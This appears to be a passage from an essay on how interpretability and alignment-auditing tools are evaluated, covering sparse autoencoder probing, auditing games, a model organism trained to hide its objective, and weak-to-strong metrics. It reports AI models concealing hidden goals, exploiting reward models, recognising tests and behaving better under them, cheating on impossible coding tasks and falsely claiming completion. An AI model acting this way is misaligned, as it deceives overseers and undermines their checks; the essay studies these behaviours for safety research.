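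In their main comparison, they imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and uses whichever does best on validation data. They tested whether adding sparse autoencoders to five ordinary methods improved performance on new data. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have picked the autoencoder on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered average performance. Average performance did not improve meaningfully with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons on mislabelled data and on types of text that differed from the training data, logistic regression did at least as well overall as sparse autoencoders.

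The team also came close to reporting a success. Sparse autoencoder classifiers that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the team let them use features from every token, this rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use every token too. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they had repeatedly been fooled by promising results until they found a strong baseline, and that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

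In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test closer to AI safety. They trained classifiers to recognise prompts from users seeking help with something harmful, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for testing, with different jailbreaks and sources in the test set. They had predicted that a classifier with only a few features would ignore superficial patterns and handle the change better.

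Instead, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the gap came from information the autoencoders lost, because a linear probe given the rebuilt activations instead of the originals scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts.

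The sparse autoencoders did help the team find flaws in the data. While looking at the most useful features, the team noticed one for question marks and found that only the harmless examples contained questions. A classifier could have used that pattern without learning anything about harm. The team removed this and similar flaws, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues also found similar flaws using features. They later found them with ordinary logistic regression too, though the features made them easier to spot.

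Smith and colleagues deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in it. They wrote that their own results alone would not have been enough to change course, but that several other teams had also found sparse autoencoders disappointing.

These three results are not fully independent. AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments and DeepMind's test all used Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders, and Nanda was a senior author of two of the three. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the three would provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent results. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model with different autoencoders, which makes a fault specific to Gemma Scope less likely.

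### What the defenders argued

In an exchange about DeepMind's results, Marks argued that the experiment did not test the central claim for sparse autoencoders. It tested whether relying on a few sensible concepts helps a classifier cope with unfamiliar data, which could be false even if the autoencoder perfectly split every activation into concepts that people could understand. Smith and colleagues partly agree, since they wrote that they had become much less sure that an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe.

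Nanda replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts. Nanda had also changed position because of several other things, including failures on other tasks and the small number of convincing successes. If sparse autoencoders were as good as people hoped, finding a use for them should not have been so hard.

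Marks thought the most promising use was on problems for which nobody has the right labels. In one experiment, a classifier that read short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Researchers used sparse autoencoder features to remove that reliance without examples that separated gender from the property they wanted to classify. A linear probe needs such examples. However, deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks said this lowered his confidence that sparse autoencoders would work on harder cases.

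Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the steering result. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches in each of several forums. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA's result in AxBench, though still below prompting. This shows that some features steer far better than the average one in AxBench, but the comparison with LoRA is not fair, because LoRA was scored on Wu and colleagues' original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected features partly for signs that they would steer well and tuned the strength for each one. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the original ones, which suggests that the new labels were easier.

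### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this experience into a general method. The team would choose a concrete goal that matters for safety, find a task on current models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. Looking back at 2024, the team said it had made significant tactical errors by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity. Nobody could say how much a somewhat lower reconstruction error mattered. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had learned little about whether sparse autoencoders would produce a readable account of any activation.

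The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. Subtracting that direction while the model ran raised the misalignment rate to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, although in 2024 DeepMind's team would have expected them to make such steering easier.

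This result also means that some of the fall in blackmail that Leike reported, starting with the same model, may have come from the model recognising the tests. But subtracting the direction could itself have caused misbehaviour if the direction also contained something related to misalignment. DeepMind's team does not think this happened, but calls it an important possibility to check.

The team still regards sparse autoencoders as powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it.

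The retreat was a change of direction by an influential team and some others, while much of the field kept working on sparse autoencoders. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), from September, calls them a central technique of the field and lists uses in protein models and medical imaging. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) released a new collection for the Qwen3 models in June. Other researchers are still working out how to judge the method. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden redundancy among features and features that mix several meanings.

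### Was it a cascade?

About 15 months passed between the first sparse autoencoder papers and AxBench. The wave of work on the method may have been a wrong cascade that outcome feedback began to break, or reasonable exploration that slowed as evidence arrived.

Much of the record is consistent with exploration. The first results were surprising, and the possible benefit was large, because a complete and readable description of a model's activations would have helped with almost everything else in interpretability. Smith and colleagues say the field's investment made most sense in the hope of transforming interpretability in this way. DeepMind's team had reasons to defend the topic because it had built Gemma Scope, yet it published its negative results within weeks of the other two teams.

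Joining despite private doubts would not prove a cascade. Suppose researchers think a new tool has a 10% chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing, while their alternative work is certain to be worth 1. The tool is worth 3 on average. A discouraging private signal that is right 70% of the time lowers the chance to about 4.5% and the average to about 1.4, still more than 1. Everyone would choose the tool whatever their private signals, even if nobody could see what others had chosen.

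Other facts are harder to explain by exploration alone. Linear probes are years older than the wave of work on sparse autoencoders, so researchers could have run these comparisons in early 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that had found sparse autoencoders unhelpful on a downstream task. An Anthropic test from October 2024 had found that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage, but it used one dataset and a baseline that Kantamneni and colleagues consider weak. Researchers spent much of the intervening time improving reconstruction, where each new design could show a gain. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the eight designs on their own tasks and found that the newer ones were not significantly better.

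Most likely, many people had good reasons to start, and easy proxies then kept them going longer than necessary. The available evidence can't show how many also copied each other. DeepMind's explanation of why it joined is useful, but people looking back on a decision tend to remember having had their own reasons.

A better record would include what researchers believed before they knew what others were choosing. A training programme could ask applicants to rank approaches and estimate each one's chance of success, then show them how many people already worked on each, and ask again. If many applicants moved to the popular approach only after seeing the numbers, that would be evidence of herding. To tell a cascade from a herd held together by rewards, the programme would have to ask both which approach applicants thought was best and which they would join. Dated notes on failed pilot experiments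 would also help, since researchers in a cascade should have many private doubts that did not affect their choices.

### Auditing games

A labelled dataset can test a tool only on concepts that someone thought to label. An auditor who inspects a new model doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. To recreate that situation, one team can train a model organism with a hidden flaw and challenge others to find it. Because the team knows what the flaw is, it can tell when auditors miss it as well as check what they report.

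The best-known example is the model organism in the 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks explains that it pursues whatever reward models rate highly. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, can have faults that the model learns to exploit. The model organism's training included documents describing its objective, which it can state but conceals unless someone finds a clever way to draw it out. It also generalised from the objective to bad behaviour that its makers did not directly train.

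Auditors who did not know the objective then looked for it. DeepMind's team counts finding this hidden goal as a success for sparse autoencoders, which fits its view that they are best for discovery. However, some auditors also had the training data, and searching the documents by meaning proved a strong alternative. Anyone who found one of the revealing documents would understand most of the problem at once. DeepMind's team doubts that this shortcut would work on a model that had picked up a hidden goal by accident, because nobody would have written documents explaining the goal.

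Human auditors can play such a game only once, since they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's Alignment Science team therefore built AI auditing agents, which can start afresh each time. It ran them repeatedly on the hidden-objective model with different sets of tools and measured how often they succeeded. Interpretability tools and the search through training data seemed to help most. Marks said this was possibly the strongest evidence yet that interpretability had made progress towards being useful for alignment.

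The evidence is still narrow, since all of these full audits used one model organism. The team also adjusted its agents on the same model it used to test them, and someone who knows the hidden flaw can accidentally steer an agent towards it while writing its instructions. Marks notes that most of the work in an audit is forming the right suspicion, which is then relatively easy to confirm.

### A measure of progress and its critics

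Marks thought alignment research lacked a measure of progress, and he proposed using these games to provide one for alignment auditing. In his proposal, an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on a standard set of test models. For instance, someone who develops a tool for comparing two versions of a model would give that tool to an agent and see whether the agent more often discovers that training on insecure code had made one version broadly misaligned.

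A shared measure like this could shorten a wrong cascade among auditing tools, because neglected tools would be tested the same way as popular ones. It would also make published results easier to compare. Marks points out that researchers who disturb a model's activations to reveal hidden behaviour have each tested their techniques differently, so it is hard to tell which technique is best.

Building the test models takes the most work. Marks estimated that the hidden-objective model took 8 to 12 person-months, more than he thought most people would expect. Probably about 30% of that went into developing and testing the technique of training on documents. He guessed that another model of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 person-months. At that rate, ten more would take 15 to 30 person-months. That is manageable for a large company but a lot for a small academic group.

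Fabien Roger agreed that good model organisms are the hard and important part, but saw less need for auditing agents. Roger expects a technique to succeed almost always or almost never on a given model organism, so people can usually see whether it works by trying it themselves. Whether a tool obviously helps matters much more than whether it raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. Roger also expects a tool's performance to vary greatly between model organisms, whereas capability gains often carry over from one benchmark to another.

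Marks replied that without agents the test would not be repeatable, and that he probably took intermediate success rates more seriously. It takes about 200 runs with each set of tools for a difference between 50% and 60% to reach twice its standard error. That supports Marks, since agents can do that many runs and human teams can't. But if Roger is right about how much results vary, the 400 runs provide a lot of evidence about one model organism and very little about the next. The money would then be better spent on more varied model organisms than on more runs.

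Ryan Greenblatt thought the proposal reasonable but worried that the test models would differ too much from the misaligned systems that concern him most. Present models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can often expose them by provoking them in conversation, but Greenblatt does not expect this to work on the most dangerous systems. Auditing methods could therefore do well on the test models by using conversational tricks that later stop working. Tools might also help today's AI agents only by making up for their limited abilities, in which case they would help a human auditor much less, because a human could put in more effort instead.

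Marks shares some of these concerns. The hidden-objective model went through so much unusual training that it is less coherent than a model a company would release. He wrote that if all the evidence for auditing tools came from model organisms, researchers would run a huge risk of developing tools that work only on model organisms. He therefore also wants tests on flaws that arose naturally, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy or Claude Sonnet 3.7's reward hacking. But nobody knows all of a real model's flaws, so the organisers of such a test can't be sure what the auditors missed.

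### Answers withheld from training

Weak-to-strong experiments imitate a future in which people have to supervise systems that are better than they are. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of questions, making some mistakes. Researchers train a stronger model on those labels, withholding the known correct answers, then use those answers to check whether it outperforms the weak model.

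The usual score is the performance gap recovered, from work by Burns and colleagues in 2023. If W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, and C is its accuracy after training on correct answers, the score is

(S − W) / (C − W).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels instead, it closes 15 points of the 20-point gap, so the score is 75%. A score of zero means the strong model is no better than the weak one, and 100% means the weak model's mistakes did no harm.

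Because a computer can calculate this score without human judgement, AI agents can try one training method after another and keep whatever raises it. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wen and colleagues as an example of agents optimising alignment metrics. They expect that, at this stage, people will keep the harder job of deciding whether a higher score reflects better alignment or only a method that suits the metric.

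Every score gives some information about the withheld answers, so repeated attempts gradually reveal them. The highest of many scores also tends to be inflated by luck. If agents try 100 equally good methods and each measured score has a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest will on average be about 10 points above the methods' true score. The secret benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' experiment guarded against both problems.

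Agents may also look for the withheld answers by other means, and the test is reliable only if they can't reach them. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, and that GPT-5.5 falsely says it has finished such a task in 29% of samples. A research agent that has run out of good ideas is in a similar, though less extreme, position.

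Even a genuine score of 100% would not show that the method works with human supervisors. A weak model's mistakes may look quite random to a stronger model, which can then learn the task and ignore them. But people make systematic mistakes, and a very capable model might learn to predict them and give the answers that people wrongly prefer. The experiment would detect this only if the weak model's errors were similar enough to human ones. Researchers also could not calculate C for questions that no person can answer, because they would not have the correct answers.

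### How much resemblance a test needs

DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write about their intention to lie. Such a detector would fail on a model that deceived people strategically. For similar reasons, the team asks for stronger justification when a project relies on specially built model organisms or very small models, whose quirks may not appear in the most advanced systems.

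Suppose a test always identifies the better of two approaches if powerful systems resemble the test model in the relevant ways, and is no better than a coin toss if they don't. If the chance of that resemblance is s, the test picks the better approach with probability (1 + s)/2. At s = 20%, that is 60%, which is too weak to break a wrong cascade if private signals are right 70% of the time. To break one, s would have to be at least 40%.

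Using varied test models can help, because a tool that succeeds on all of them probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one. Researchers can also check whether the tools that do best on planted flaws also do best on flaws that developers discovered only after release. This check is possible only with models that people could study safely, so it provides less evidence about systems that can hide their flaws from everyone who looks.
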